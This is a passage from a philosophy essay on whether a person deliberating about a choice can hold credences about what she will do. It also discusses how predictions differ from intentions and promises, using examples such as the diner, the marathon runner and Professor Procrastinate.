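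His reply works if the diner's authority is like that of a witness, who should be believed because she has better evidence. But Price may mean authority more like that of an umpire, whose ruling settles the matter for the match. An umpire doesn't work out her ruling by asking how she is likely to rule, and a spectator who forecasts it has not made a rival ruling. Still, an umpire watching a replay can suspect that she is about to overturn the call. Authority of this kind explains why the diner shouldn't treat her 70 per cent chance of choosing the red as a reason to choose it, but not why she can't agree with the waiter's figure.

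### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce agrees that a person's beliefs about her own decisions are special in some way, but he doesn't conclude that she has none. He thinks these beliefs are self-fulfilling under the right conditions. His argument, which draws on David Velleman's idea of "epistemic freedom", goes roughly as follows for the diner.

1. She regards the order as up to her, so she is sure that if she decides on the red she will order it. All her evidence about the order therefore comes through evidence about her decision.
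2. Becoming sure that she has decided on the red would make it true that she has, and the same goes for the white.
3. Whichever of these beliefs she adopts, adopting it gives her the evidence that supports it. So her earlier evidence, including all those evenings of red wine, does not oblige her to adopt one and not the other.
4. What moves her is how good the wines seem. As the red comes to look better, she grows more confident that she is deciding on it, and this growing confidence is evidence in its own favour. She has decided when she is certain.

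Step 4 would be wishful thinking in most other matters. Someone who grows more confident of fine weather because she wants a picnic has no more evidence for it than before. Joyce thinks the diner is not engaged in wishful thinking, because her belief helps to bring about what she believes.

Joyce derives from this what he calls the evidential autonomy thesis (2007), that a rational agent may legitimately ignore, while deliberating, any evidence she has about what she is likely to do. He restricts the thesis to acts that she is now deliberating about and that she thinks depend only on her decision, so it doesn't permit her to ignore evidence about what she will do next month.

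It is not obvious when this freedom begins. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* describes a coin that has "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is made true by landing that way, but someone could still have good evidence beforehand that the coin is biased. The same seems to hold for the diner. When she opens the wine list, a credence of 0.7 that she will order red does not make itself true, since she may well end up ordering white. So Joyce has explained why she may set her record aside when deciding, but he has given no reason to think the record was a bad guide to what she would do.

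Ratoff (2024) defends a more extreme view, on which intentions are beliefs about what one will do, and practical reasoning is just predicting one's acts from the evidence. On that view, deliberation could hardly rule out prediction, because it would be a kind of prediction. Joyce does not go so far. In his account, the diner's beliefs change because of her opinion of the wines, not her record.

### Whether Joyce and Levi disagree

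*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* argues that Joyce and Levi largely agree, although Joyce presents himself as Levi's opponent. Ramsey and Levi use "belief" for states that must be responsive to evidence. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas an intention succeeds when the world comes to fit it. On this usage, the diner's growing inclination towards the red is a partly formed intention, and she can only form a belief about her order afterwards. Joyce calls the same inclination a belief, but insists that it is radically unlike other beliefs. Levi would not deny that she can form intentions, and Joyce does not say that she must base them on her record. He even says that it is always a fallacy to infer that one should do something from how likely or unlikely one is to do it.

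This account is convincing about what the two men say about the diner, but less so about the man who must choose between Aleppo and Damascus. If he thinks he is unlikely to go to Damascus, then Death is probably waiting in Aleppo, and causal decision theory gives him a reason to go to Damascus. Joyce called this form of reasoning fallacious in 2002, but his later account of such cases depends on it.

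The article answers this in a note that separates deliberation as a whole from each step within it. After one step, the man can infer from his partly formed intention how likely he is to go to Aleppo, and he can use that credence in the next step. He never treats the act he is considering at a given step as something to be discovered. This is coherent, but it allows credences about the options during a process that most people would call deliberation. Levi wanted to keep them out until the choice was over, so reconciling the two views requires him to give up more than Joyce does.

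### Transparency

Liu and Price think the strong thesis really rests on a feature of first-person thought called transparency, a term Richard Moran takes from Roy Edgley. If someone asks the diner whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window instead of examining her state of mind, and says yes if it is raining. If the question is whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, or whether the waiter believes it is raining now, she has to look for evidence about a state of mind. Only her own present beliefs are "transparent" to her in Edgley's sense, meaning that she can't separate the question of whether she thinks it is raining from the question of whether it is.

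In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Moran explains this by distinguishing two kinds of question a person can ask about her own mind. She answers a theoretical question by giving a true description of her attitude, and a deliberative question by forming or endorsing one. She normally answers "What do I believe?" by answering "What am I to believe?", which requires her to consider what is true. He thinks the same holds for action. To answer "What am I going to do now?", she considers the reasons for each act, makes up her mind, and then knows what she will do. Liu and Price use this to argue for a version of the strong thesis.

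1. There are two paths to knowledge of what one will do, a theoretical path that starts from evidence about oneself and a deliberative path that starts from reasons for acting.
2. While a person is deliberating about an act, the question what she will do becomes, for her, the question what to do.
3. So she can answer it only by the deliberative path, and the theoretical path is closed to her.
4. A credence that rests on evidence about oneself belongs to the theoretical path.
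5. So while she is deliberating, she has no credence of that kind about what she will do.

The conclusion holds only if "agent", "deliberation" and "credence" have fairly narrow meanings. "Agent" has to mean whatever takes responsibility for the result of the deliberation. If the diner's phone estimated her orders from her past purchases, someone could call her and the phone together an agent, and that agent would have a credence about her order all evening. Liu and Price don't object to this way of talking, but the phone takes no responsibility for her choice. "Deliberation" has to mean the act of making up one's mind, not the whole evening of reading, chatting and wavering. "Credence" has to mean an estimate that rests on evidence about oneself and still has its usual role, so an estimate that the diner merely remembers from lunch does not count.

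Liu and Price say explicitly that nothing prevents an agent from having a credence that comes from tentative deliberation. In Hájek's original example, the diner says "two in three" because she leans slightly towards the red. Liu and Price accept this figure if her leaning comes from comparing the wines, and object only if she gets it from her old receipts. This concession makes their thesis considerably weaker than the one Spohn and Levi defended, which ruled out the figure whatever its source.

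Even the weaker thesis depends on step 3, which does not follow from the facts about transparency. People normally say what they believe by thinking about the world, but they sometimes learn about their beliefs in other ways. A manager who considers his colleague's work may conclude that she is competent, and then notice that he checks everything she sends him and nothing from anyone else. This is evidence that he doesn't quite believe his conclusion, and he can take it in while he is still thinking about her work. Moran argues that nobody could treat all of his own attitudes as mere data, because he would then have no attitudes left to observe. That is plausible, but a person could still treat one attitude this way for a while. Moran also allows that someone may have a purely predictive basis for knowing what he will do, although he thinks this is not the normal case.

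Liu and Price reply that, for someone who is deciding, the question of what she expects to do merely repeats the question of what to do. Their example is a guest ordering breakfast. But suppose a restaurant has one bottle of a red wine left, and the waiter asks a diner how likely she is to order it, so that he knows whether to keep it for her. She can say "quite likely, I usually do" without ordering it, and both of them will understand that she hasn't. So she can distinguish the question of what she is likely to do from the question of what to do.

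### Miss Marple in the garden

Hájek's objections from updating concern how credences change. Under the usual rule, called conditionalization, someone who learns a piece of evidence E should change her credence in any proposition X to the credence she previously had in X given E:

new P(X) = old P(X given E).

Suppose that at lunch the diner has a credence of 0.5 in ordering red tonight, and a credence of 0.8 in ordering red given that the kitchen is serving lamb. If she then learns that it is, her credence in ordering red should rise to 0.8. On the strong thesis, she loses this credence when she starts to deliberate at seven, and gains a new one when she decides ten minutes later. This updating rule can't produce either change, because it only replaces one credence with another.

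The Reflection Principle, which requires a present credence to equal the average of one's expected later credences, fails only for the minutes in between. At lunch she might assign probability 0.5 to being certain of red at ten past seven, and 0.5 to being certain of white. Her average future credence in red is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, as the principle requires, but at one minute past seven she has no credence in red to average.

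Liu and Price answer with the example of Agatha Christie's detective Miss Marple. Until lunch, Marple is 75 per cent confident that the butler did it. At lunch she discovers new evidence, and she spends the afternoon pacing the garden, working out what it means. A constable who reported that afternoon that she is 75 per cent confident would mislead his superiors, but he could not properly give them any other figure. She has no credence while she is thinking, just as an airport arrivals board shows no time while its flaps are turning. Anyone who needs time to think will have gaps like this and can expect them in advance. If Marple knows in the morning that she will spend the afternoon thinking, a literal reading of Reflection would imply that she has no credence before lunch either. Liu and Price conclude that deliberation is just another kind of updating, and that its gaps are equally harmless.

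They are right that a theory of real people must allow for such gaps. Conditionalization determines what Marple should end up believing, but not what she should believe in the meantime. To that extent, the comparison is a good answer to the complaint that gaps would be disastrous for probability theory.

The comparison with Marple gives much less support to the strong thesis. Marple's old credence is out of date because she has new evidence, whereas the diner has only opened a wine list. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and use transparency to explain it, so the comparison can't support the thesis independently of transparency. Lacking a credence also differs from being forbidden to have one. If the inspector ran in from the garden and asked whether to put a guard on the butler before tea, Marple could sensibly say that he was still more likely guilty than not. Nobody would think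 she had made a mistake or stopped thinking about the case. The strong thesis rules out a similar remark by the diner about which wine they will probably choose.

Liu and Price use the same example to answer Hájek's objection about a person who forms credences about an unnamed agent and then discovers that she is that agent. Suppose it occurs to Marple that the butler is a man she once saw trying on a bowler in a hat shop. She had hardly considered whether that man was the murderer, but that question immediately comes under review too. Liu and Price add that once the person discovers "it is me", she can reach the answer by deliberating, and can no longer reach it the way she did before.

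Hájek has harder versions of the case, in which the person never finds out who she is. To adapt them to the restaurant, suppose that a screen behind the bar shows two customers from the back, both reading wine lists. The diner knows that she is one of them but not which. She thinks it 0.999 likely that she is the woman on the left. She has a credence of 0.7 that the woman on the left will order red and 0.2 that the woman on the right will. If learning which one she is would not change these figures, her credence that she herself will order red is

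0.999 × 0.7 + 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.6995.

To obey the strong thesis, she must give up at least one of these credences. If she gives up only the one about the woman on the left, but she is the woman on the right, she still has a credence about her own act and cannot tell that she has violated the thesis. Hájek concludes that she can be sure of obeying it only if she has no credence about either woman. Liu and Price could reply that discovering who she is would change the numbers, because it would close the theoretical path, but this again assumes step 3 of their argument.

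### Predicting with one part of the mind and choosing with another

Rabinowicz suggests a way to make the disappearance of a credence less mysterious. The diner's mind may have one part, or "module", that estimates probabilities and another that makes choices. The choosing module needs some of these estimates, such as how likely the red is to be good, but it may have to work without the estimate of how likely she is to order the red. Her credence of 0.7 would then remain in the estimating module, along with the evidence for it, but be unavailable for choosing.

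Liu and Price describe two imaginary creatures, Partial Dice Head and Total Dice Head. Partial Dice Head decides whether to move left or right by tossing a coin inside its head. While the coin is in the air, the rest of its mind can think about the coin. If it knows the coin is fair, it can have a credence of 1/2 that it will go left. Total Dice Head has no coin, so it unplugs its whole processor and tosses that. It can't consider any evidence until a small device plugs the processor back in. Liu and Price observe that we are like Total Dice Head if choosing takes up all our attention. On the modular reading, we are more like Partial Dice Head.

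But if the modular reading is correct, the diner does have an option-credence, since a person has whatever credences her mind contains. The strong thesis then becomes a claim about which part of her mind may use it. In a 2015 talk, Price similarly suggested that a deliberating agent may have credences about her options but that they are "muted", so that they no longer help guide her decision. Hájek welcomes this as a retreat, since a muted credence is still a credence. He also asks what makes it a credence if, as many philosophers hold, a credence is defined by what it does. This question seems easier to answer than he suggests, because the diner's credence of 0.7 might play no part in her choice and still lead her to tell the waiter to keep the last bottle.

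### Vavova's middle position

Vavova also thinks that a deliberating agent keeps her credences but should use them differently. In one of her examples, taken from Berislav Marušić, a woman is thinking about running a marathon. She has kept 30 per cent of her past resolutions to exercise, so there seems to be a 30 per cent chance that she will stick to the training. In a second version, she would certainly stick to it, but the organisers allot places by lottery and she has a 30 per cent chance of getting one. A bookmaker taking bets on whether she will run should offer the same odds in both cases. Vavova thinks the woman herself should view the two chances differently, because only sticking to the training is up to her. If she treats her persistence as a lottery, she gets the facts wrong and may also bring about the failure she expects.

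Vavova revives the argument, criticised by Hájek, that predicting one's own act means treating oneself as a mere object moved by outside causes. Hájek objected that onlookers would then also have to treat people as mere objects when predicting their acts, which they plainly needn't do. Vavova accepts that onlookers do disregard agency in this way. A bookmaker predicting what a woman will do disregards her agency, but this is harmless because he is asking only what will happen.

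Vavova thinks the woman should still take the 30 per cent into account. A smoker who forgets how hard it is to quit may try at a stressful time and without help. So the evidence is relevant to how to act and perhaps to whether to try, and the woman must have some attitude to it. Vavova sketches two ways to describe that attitude without leaving a gap in her credences. The woman might accept that the objective chance of failing is the same in both cases, but have a lower credence that she will fail in the case that is up to her. Or she might give the same estimate in both cases but hold it less firmly for the training.

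The first suggestion is hard to accept. All the resolutions in her record were also up to her, and she kept only 30 per cent of them. If she always bets on her persistence at 50 per cent because it is up to her, she will lose money to the bookmaker. The second suggestion is more plausible, since a record of past resolutions is a rougher guide than the known odds of a lottery. But the record is just as rough a guide for the bookmaker, so it doesn't give the agent grounds for a different view.

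The two cases do seem to differ in what she can do about them. In a draft, Hieronymi distinguishes whether an outcome is uncertain from whether it is impervious to a person's efforts. If a genetic condition has a 30 per cent chance of becoming fatal whatever the person does, the outcome is both uncertain and impervious. It is reasonable to plan around such an outcome but pointless to make a decision about it. An outcome can also be certain without being impervious, if it depends on a decision and the decision itself is certain. The woman can therefore have a credence of 0.3 in both versions of the marathon and still treat them differently, because only in the first can she improve her chances by getting up earlier.

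### What is verbal in the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about words. Joyce and Levi can agree about what goes on in the diner's mind even if one calls her inclination towards the red a special kind of belief and the other calls it half an intention. It also makes little difference whether an estimate she remembers but is not using counts as a credence, or whether a woman and her phone count as one agent.

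Other disagreements remain even when everyone uses the words in the same way. Joyce says that a deliberating agent need not proportion her beliefs about her act to her earlier evidence, which suggests that she could if she liked. Although it sets out to reconcile Joyce with Levi, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* calls this claim too weak, because she no longer weighs such evidence at all and doesn't have the option of using it.

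In a draft paper, Hieronymi denies that deliberating about a choice makes a person unable to predict it. Hieronymi accepts that a person can form a view of her future either from evidence or from reasons for acting, and that no amount of predicting constitutes a decision, but denies that she has to leave one standpoint to take up the other. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is confident that she will, and she trusts her friend enough to be confident too. She hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend predicts she will. As she gradually comes to see them that way, she need not suspend her confidence in the prediction. If anything, it grows, since her friend evidently knows her well.

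This case satisfies all the narrow definitions that Liu and Price need. The woman is a single responsible agent, she is making up her mind, and her confidence rests on testimony rather than on her own tentative deliberation. They have to say that she loses this confidence, or loses access to it, whenever she returns to the decision. Levi would also object, because she seems to have ruled out not adopting. His objection is stronger, because it is hard to weigh an option seriously while taking it for granted that one won't choose it. But his objection has no force if she is only 90 per cent confident. In that case, the reason to think she must lose access to her friend's forecast is again step 3 of the argument from transparency.

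A defender can still say that she switches between predicting and deciding too quickly to notice, and that the diner does the same when the waiter asks about his last bottle. That may be true of some people, but it would be a discovery about human attention, and nobody could establish it by reflecting on what it means to deliberate.

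## How a prediction differs from an intention and a promise

People who rely on what a person tells them need to know whether she is predicting or deciding, even if she can do both at once. Liu and Price imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast whose landlady asks whether he will have toast this morning, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. If he says he will have toast this morning, he has placed an order. The landlady may charge him for it even if he doesn't eat it, and if he says no, he can't complain when he gets none. His answer about tomorrow only tells her what he is inclined to do, or thinks he will do. If he says yes every day and never orders toast the next morning, she has some reason to be annoyed, but she can't charge him. To charge him, she would have to ask a different question, and probably change the house rules so that guests order a day ahead.

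A lodger who says "I'll have toast" may be making a commitment, expressing an intention or predicting his own choice. If he says it to his landlady about this morning's breakfast, he is making a commitment, which is a statement that gives others a claim on the speaker's future conduct, so that breaking it wrongs them or brings a penalty. If he says it to his wife on the stairs after making up his mind, he is expressing an intention, and he can still change his mind without wronging anyone. If he says it about tomorrow because he has noticed that he always gives in to the smell, he is making a self-forecast, which is a prediction of what he himself will do.

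One remark can do several of these things at once. An order usually expresses an intention too, and gives the landlady good evidence about what the guest will eat. But a guest who orders toast just to please her, without intending to eat it, still has to pay.

### Where the mistake lies

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe contrasts predictions with expressions of intention, and denies that an intuitive grasp of the contrast is enough to build a theory on. One of her examples is the remark "I am going to fail this exam." Most people would take this as a prediction, or in Anscombe's word an "estimate", based on how little the student has studied. But he might also intend to fail. Marušić and Schwenkler suggest in *Intending is Believing* that he might want to impress someone he is in love with. The sentence is the same in both cases, so its grammar doesn't show whether he is making a prediction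 or expressing an intention.

Anscombe looks instead at the reasons he would give. Reasons for a prediction should show that he is likely to fail, while reasons for an intention should show that failing would be a good thing to bring about, given what he wants. So a listener can ask why he is going to fail and see whether he gives a cause or a purpose. Sometimes the same fact could serve as either. Marušić and Schwenkler point out that a student might mention how hard the exam is because it makes him expect to fail, or because he wants to fail it to prove a point.

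Lennertz (2023), in *Uncertainty and Intention*, describes someone who always sleepwalks to the store when she naps. Just before lying down, she says, "I will go to the store today." This is a pure prediction of her own act, since she believes she will go but doesn't intend to. Lennertz infers that such sentences directly express a belief, and that listeners work out any intention from the context. A speaker can cancel the suggestion that she intends to go by adding that a friend will drag her there, but she can't deny the belief without taking back what she said.

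The two kinds of statement also go wrong in different ways. If the student predicts that he will fail and then passes, his judgement was wrong. If he says that he intends to fail but fills in the right answers out of habit, he went wrong in what he did, not in what he said. As Anscombe puts it, in a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intention, "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance." Likewise, if the guest decides on toast but absent-mindedly ticks porridge on the breakfast card, he should correct the card, whereas if the landlady forecast toast and he wanted porridge, she should correct her forecast.

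Anscombe's point doesn't apply when an act fails because of a false belief about what is possible. If there is no bread in the house, the guest made a mistake of judgement. The point also doesn't apply if he changes his mind. He may have a good reason to prefer porridge by the time he sits down, and then he has made no mistake in judgement or performance.

### Whether intending involves believing

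Suppose the guest has already decided to have toast tomorrow. It is not obvious that he must also believe he will have it. If he must, then every intention comes with a prediction, and a person who decides to do something difficult has to believe she will do it, however often she has failed before.

Paul Grice noticed in 1971 that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not." The oddity is easy to explain if intending to do something involves believing that one will. But Grice also worried that if deciding meant adopting a belief without evidence, it would be "a case of licensed wishful thinking" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He therefore held that people infer what they will do from the state of their will and what they know about their abilities.

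The best counterexample to Grice is a forgetful man who intends to post some bills on his way to work. He has made up his mind, but he doesn't believe he will post them, because he knows how forgetful he is. One reply is that he only intends to try. But he also knows that if he forgets the bills he won't even try, so this reply doesn't help much. Also, some remarks of the kind Grice had in mind don't sound odd. Marušić and Schwenkler describe Annie, who says that she intends to go to a party but may just end up watching Netflix. They think that "I intend to go" usually expresses less than a full intention, much as "I believe it's raining" expresses less than full conviction, and that someone who has really decided says "I'll go." If so, Grice's evidence may show more about the words "I will" than about intentions.

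David Velleman, whose idea of epistemic freedom Joyce borrows, takes intentions to be a kind of belief. On his early view, an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation that a person forms because she wants it to come true. He thinks people have a general desire to know what they are doing, which gives them a motive to do what they expect of themselves. Once the guest expects to have toast, he acquires a motive to have it. As in Joyce's account of the diner, he has the evidence for his expectation only once he forms it, and Velleman thinks this is enough to support the expectation.

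Michael Bratman objected that the desire for self-knowledge would move people far too often. A man who expects to trip over a step, or to mispronounce a word, would have a motive to do so, and nobody seems to have such motives. Velleman can say that these expectations aren't intentions, because the man doesn't form them out of a desire that they come true. But the desire for self-knowledge should still give him a motive to trip. Rae Langton also objected that Velleman turns intention into a leap of faith. Someone might be able to jump a wide chasm only if he believed he would succeed. If it is enough that the belief will make itself true, he may adopt it with no evidence that he can jump that far.

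Kieran Setiya makes a weaker claim, which allows for doubt. A man recovering from paralysis in one hand tries to clench his fist while under anaesthetic, with the hand behind his back. He succeeds but can't tell that he has, so he seems to clench it intentionally without believing that he is doing so. Setiya's condition, quoted in Sinhababu (2013), *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, is that a person who does something intentionally must either believe that he is doing it or at least have gained some confidence that he is. (He may also do it by doing other things that meet the condition.) Similarly, Setiya says that forming an intention to do something later makes a person more confident that she will do it than she would otherwise have been. The forgetful man fits this claim, since he would be even less likely to post the bills if he had never decided to.

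The hardest cases for Setiya are probably intentions that make the intended result less likely. Hájek's sleeper, who has a million dollars at stake, may intend to fall asleep and, because he intends to, be less confident that he will. Setiya could reply that nobody falls asleep intentionally, and that the man intends only to lie still in the dark. That reply is plausible for sleep, but less so for a shy speaker who intends to sound relaxed and knows that he never does when he intends to.

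Bratman denies that intending to do something requires any belief that one will do it. He regards intentions as parts of plans. They control what a person does, she tends not to reconsider them, and she reasons from them about the means she will need. In his example, he intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but doubts that he will, because once he is on his bicycle he tends to ride home on autopilot. His intention has to be consistent with his beliefs, and it is, since he doesn't believe that he *won't* stop. Similarly, Alfred Mele's basketball player intends to make a free throw but thinks there is a good chance he will miss.

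Marušić and Schwenkler object that people plan as though they will do what they intend. Petra, who intends to be in Paris in February, arranges to meet friends there and not in New York. This would be puzzling if she thought it an open question whether she would go. Bratman's cyclist seems to have reason to hesitate before telling a friend to meet him at the bookshop at six, but this suggests only that some further plans need more confidence than the intention does. He can still put his wallet in his bag and look up the shop's closing time, which someone with no intention of stopping would not do.

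Richard Holton makes room for doubt in another way, by proposing that intentions, like beliefs, can be partial. Lennertz has a good test case. On a busy Friday you hear that there are no eggs and say, "I will probably go to the store today." This is more than a forecast, because if you then lent a friend your car for the whole day, knowing that you needed it to get to the store, you would violate a norm that applies to people who intend something. Lennertz thinks that you have either an ordinary intention without the belief that you will go, or a partial intention that doesn't commit you to going. Either way, intending to do something can't imply both believing that you will do it and being committed to doing it.

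Annie has only half decided, so partial intention describes her well. It describes the cyclist less well, because he has fully decided to stop at the bookshop and doubts only whether he will remember. Marušić and Schwenkler use two kinds of partial intention to defend their view that an intention *is* a belief, held because of reasons for acting and not because of evidence. Some intentions are weak, like Annie's. Others leave out some circumstances, as Petra's intention to fly to Paris doesn't cover a volcanic eruption that grounds her flight. Marušić and Schwenkler could say that the cyclist's intention similarly leaves out the case in which he forgets. But forgetting is not much like an eruption, because he could prevent it by tying a ribbon to the handlebars.

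As Setiya says, intending to do something therefore normally makes a person more confident that she will do it. But the forgetful man and the cyclist are good evidence that the intention doesn't make her certain that she will, or even make her believe it outright. Her option-credence may rise when she decides and still be well short of 1.

### Promising what one may not do

People promise to be faithful, to be on time and to quit smoking, even though many others have promised the same things and failed. *The Promising Puzzle* describes these as some of our most important promises. Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, asks how a person can make them responsibly. If she doesn't believe she will keep her promise, she seems insincere. If she does believe it, she seems irrational, because there is a significant chance that she won't.

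The example he develops with John Schwenkler is a version of the marathon that Vavova adapted. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, imagine someone who is thinking of entering a race that allots its places by lottery. She has an 80 per cent chance of getting a place. If she gets one, and the world cooperates, she has an 80 per cent chance of actually running, because training is hard and people give up. If nothing else can stop her, the chance that she will run is

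0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

A well-informed bookmaker treats the two uncertainties alike. The fair price is $80 for a bet that pays $100 if she gets a place, and also $80 for a bet that pays $100 if she runs and returns the stake if she gets no place. The fair price is $64 for a bet that pays $100 if she runs, with no refund. He should not charge more because she has told him how determined she is, unless determined people drop out less often than one time in five.

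Marušić and Schwenkler think a runner can't treat getting a place in a race and her own choice to run as the same kind of condition. She can decide to run if she gets a place, but it would make no sense for her to decide to run if she runs. So she can sincerely tell a friend, "I'll run if I get a place," but she should not add "and if I still feel like it." They compare having a sprained ankle on the morning of the race with badly wanting to stay in bed. Her decision can allow for the ankle but not for the wish to stay in bed, because only the ankle would give her a reason not to run.

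They think the evidence should affect whether she enters and how she prepares. She may join a training group because she is less likely to keep going alone, give up casual basketball to protect her ankles, and spend the week before the race watching films about runners. But they think she shouldn't use the evidence to predict whether she will run. If she did, she would have to tell her friend that she will run, by joining a training group, but that there is a 20 per cent chance she won't. They consider this view of the future incoherent.

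They explain the error by comparing the runner with someone who reasons about whether a politician will seek office. He wants to discover something that doesn't depend on his reasoning, but whether the runner will run is supposed to depend on hers, so she doesn't need evidence for her conclusion in the way he does. Marušić similarly holds that when an act is up to us, our reasons for doing it partly determine whether it is rational to believe that we will do it. So the runner may rationally believe that she will run even though this goes against the evidence, and her promise is neither insincere nor irrational.

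Marušić and Schwenkler concede that although the runner may believe that she will run, she doesn't know it, because there is a 20 per cent chance that she will drop out. They compare her to someone who has done a long calculation by hand and has evidence that he often makes mistakes. He doesn't know the answer even if every step is right.

This concession makes it harder to see why she needs the belief. Her friend may have asked because he is deciding whether to book a hotel room near the finish, and her belief would be a bad guide for him. If he paid $99 for bets that return $100 if the runner runs, and did this for her and many similar runners who had places, he would lose an average of $19 per bet. Marušić and Schwenkler accept that no bookmaker will think as the runner does, so they can't recommend her belief to people who are relying on her. And if Bratman is right, she can intend to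 run without believing outright that she will. She can then coherently intend to run while having a credence of 0.8 that she will run if she gets a place. She can say, "I'm going to run if I get a place. I should warn you that about one in five people drop out at this stage." Her friend learns what she has decided and how far to rely on it, and she hasn't given herself permission to drop out.

### Promising to try

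An evidentialist, who holds that people should believe only what their evidence supports, can say that the runner has promised too much. In *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz (2015) argues that responsible people who see a significant chance of failing typically promise only to try, not to act. If the runner says "I'll try to run", she doesn't have to believe anything against the evidence, and her friend won't expect more than she can offer.

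Marušić had already rejected this answer. *Promising to Try (2015)* quotes his complaint that it isn't clear what someone who promises to try is committing herself to. The runner can partly meet this complaint by saying what trying will involve. She might promise to join the training group, go every Tuesday and pay the fee if she gets a place. Her friend can check whether she has done these things, and the runner can be more confident of doing each of them than of finishing a marathon.

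But she may also fail to go every Tuesday, and if she then promises only to try to go, the same question arises again. "I'll try" works best when something other than the speaker's own will could stop her. A runner with a weak ankle can try as hard as anyone and still not reach the start. "I'll try" works much less well for a promise of fidelity, which hardly anything but one's own later choice could break. A bridegroom who promised only to try to be faithful would be telling his bride that he was already considering infidelity. So D'Cruz's advice is good for many promises, but probably not for the ones that made Marušić's puzzle seem serious.

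In those cases, an evidentialist may do better to deny that a sincere promise requires a belief that one will keep it. The runner could be sincere if she intends to run, accepts that her friend may blame her if she doesn't, and hides nothing about her chances. Marušić could reply that "I promise to run, but I may well not" doesn't sound like a promise. It does sound bad, perhaps because a listener suspects the speaker of making excuses in advance. The friend has less reason to suspect this if the runner tells him about the people who drop out and adds that he may hold her to her word anyway.

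### Professor Procrastinate

In 1986, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a case that shows the opposite danger, in which a person uses a forecast of his own failure as an excuse. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to review it and is able to do so, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will put it off and never finish, which would be worse than leaving the review to someone less qualified. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to decline.

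Suppose a review by the professor is worth 10, a review by someone else is worth 6, and no review is worth 0. If his credence that he would write the review after accepting is q, accepting is worth 10q and declining is worth 6, so he should accept only if q is above 0.6. If q is 0.1, accepting is worth 1. Levi's calculation for the woman deciding whether to go to a party is similar. Actualists, such as Jackson and Pargetter, judge an act by what the agent would actually do next. Possibilists judge it by the best he could do next, so they say the professor ought to accept.

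The actualist answer is clearly right for the editor. She can't write the review for the professor, so she should give the book to someone who will write it. The answer is less clearly right for the professor, because he can change q. He could block out two mornings this week, or ask a colleague to collect a draft on Friday. If that raised q to 0.7, accepting would be worth 7 and he should accept. If he declines without considering any of this, he is treating his laziness as something he can't change.

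Marušić and Schwenkler connect their own question to this case, and say that people evade responsibility when they try to predict something that is up to them. This seems too harsh on a professor who has already tried the colleague and the blocked mornings and still written nothing. He does the editor a favour by warning her while she can still find another reviewer. But the warning doesn't clear him of blame, because he is declining on the grounds that he would do the review badly, though he could do it well. The editor may reasonably think less of him for that.

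### Four tests

These cases suggest four questions about any "I will" or "we will" statement. What would show that it was mistaken? Who may complain if it fails? What would change it, new evidence or a new decision? Does the speaker control the outcome? The table applies these questions to the breakfast and the marathon.

| Statement | What would show it mistaken | Who may complain | What would change it | Speaker's control |
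|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest: "I'll have toast" (today) | Nothing he does later; if he leaves the toast, the fault is in his conduct | The landlady, who may bill him | A new decision, if he tells her in time | Eating it, but not making it |
| Guest: "I expect I'll order toast tomorrow" | Ordering something else | The landlady, mildly, if he is always wrong | New evidence | Full |
| Runner: "I'll probably get a place" | A draw with much worse odds than she thought | Nobody, unless she was careless | New evidence | None |
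| Runner: "I'll run if I get a place" | Nothing she does later; if she stays in bed, the fault is in her conduct | Nobody, unless she promised | A new decision | Nearly full, once she has a place |
| Runner: "There's a 64% chance I'll run" | A record of similar runners who ran much more or less often | Anyone she misled by being careless | New evidence | Over running, but not over the draw |

Control is the least reliable of these tests when used alone. The guest fully controls what he orders tomorrow, yet he is only making a forecast. People also commit to things they don't fully control. When a shopkeeper promises that a parcel will arrive by Friday, the customer may complain if it is late, even if the courier is at fault. Control matters more for deciding whether a forecast is a suitable answer. If the landlady asks the guest whether he wants toast *now* and he replies that it is about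 70 per cent likely, he has avoided her question.

The test about evidence and decisions needs some care, because evidence can change an intention and a decision can change a prediction. Learning that the course is dangerous may change the runner's intention, but only by giving her a reason to decide against running. If the guest decides tonight to give up bread, his prediction about tomorrow should change too, because his decision is evidence about what he will order. But unlike revising an intention, revising a prediction doesn't require the speaker to decide anything. The guest should revise his prediction as soon as he remembers that he has never ordered toast on a Sunday, even if he hasn't begun to think about what he wants.

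The clearest test of whether someone has made a commitment is whether another person may complain if she doesn't keep it. If the runner has only told her friend that she intends to run, she can drop out and tell him so. He may be disappointed, but he has no claim against her. If she has promised him, she can't cancel the promise just by changing her mind. She needs him to release her, or a reason that he ought to accept. If she mentions the 64 per cent when she promises, she has told him how likely he is to be let down, but he may still complain if she gets a place and then stays in bed.

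"We will" raises a further difficulty. Suppose two friends have places in the race and one of them says, "We'll run." She can decide only for herself, so unless her friend has agreed, she is expressing her own intention and predicting what he will do. The answer to each test then depends on which of them fails to turn up.

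## How well people predict their own choices

People can usually estimate how likely they are to do something, such as finish an essay by Thursday, and psychologists have collected many such estimates. These don't refute the strong thesis. A judgement can be common and still be irrational, so the estimates aren't evidence that people ought to have option-credences. They also aren't evidence that people have option-credences while deliberating. A student who says she is 75 per cent sure of finishing by Thursday has normally already decided to write the essay, and Levi never objected to predictions of acts that a person isn't now choosing. To test his claim, an experimenter would have to get a credence from someone in the middle of a choice, and then show that she hadn't stopped choosing in order to give it.

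Experiments can show how far to rely on people's numerical predictions of their own choices, which matters to the people who make them. White (2020) argues in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* that people's predictions about what they will freely and intentionally do can affect what they ought to do, because imperfect people have a responsibility to manage themselves. Professor Procrastinate can't manage himself well if he has no idea how likely he is to write the review.

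### Finishing times

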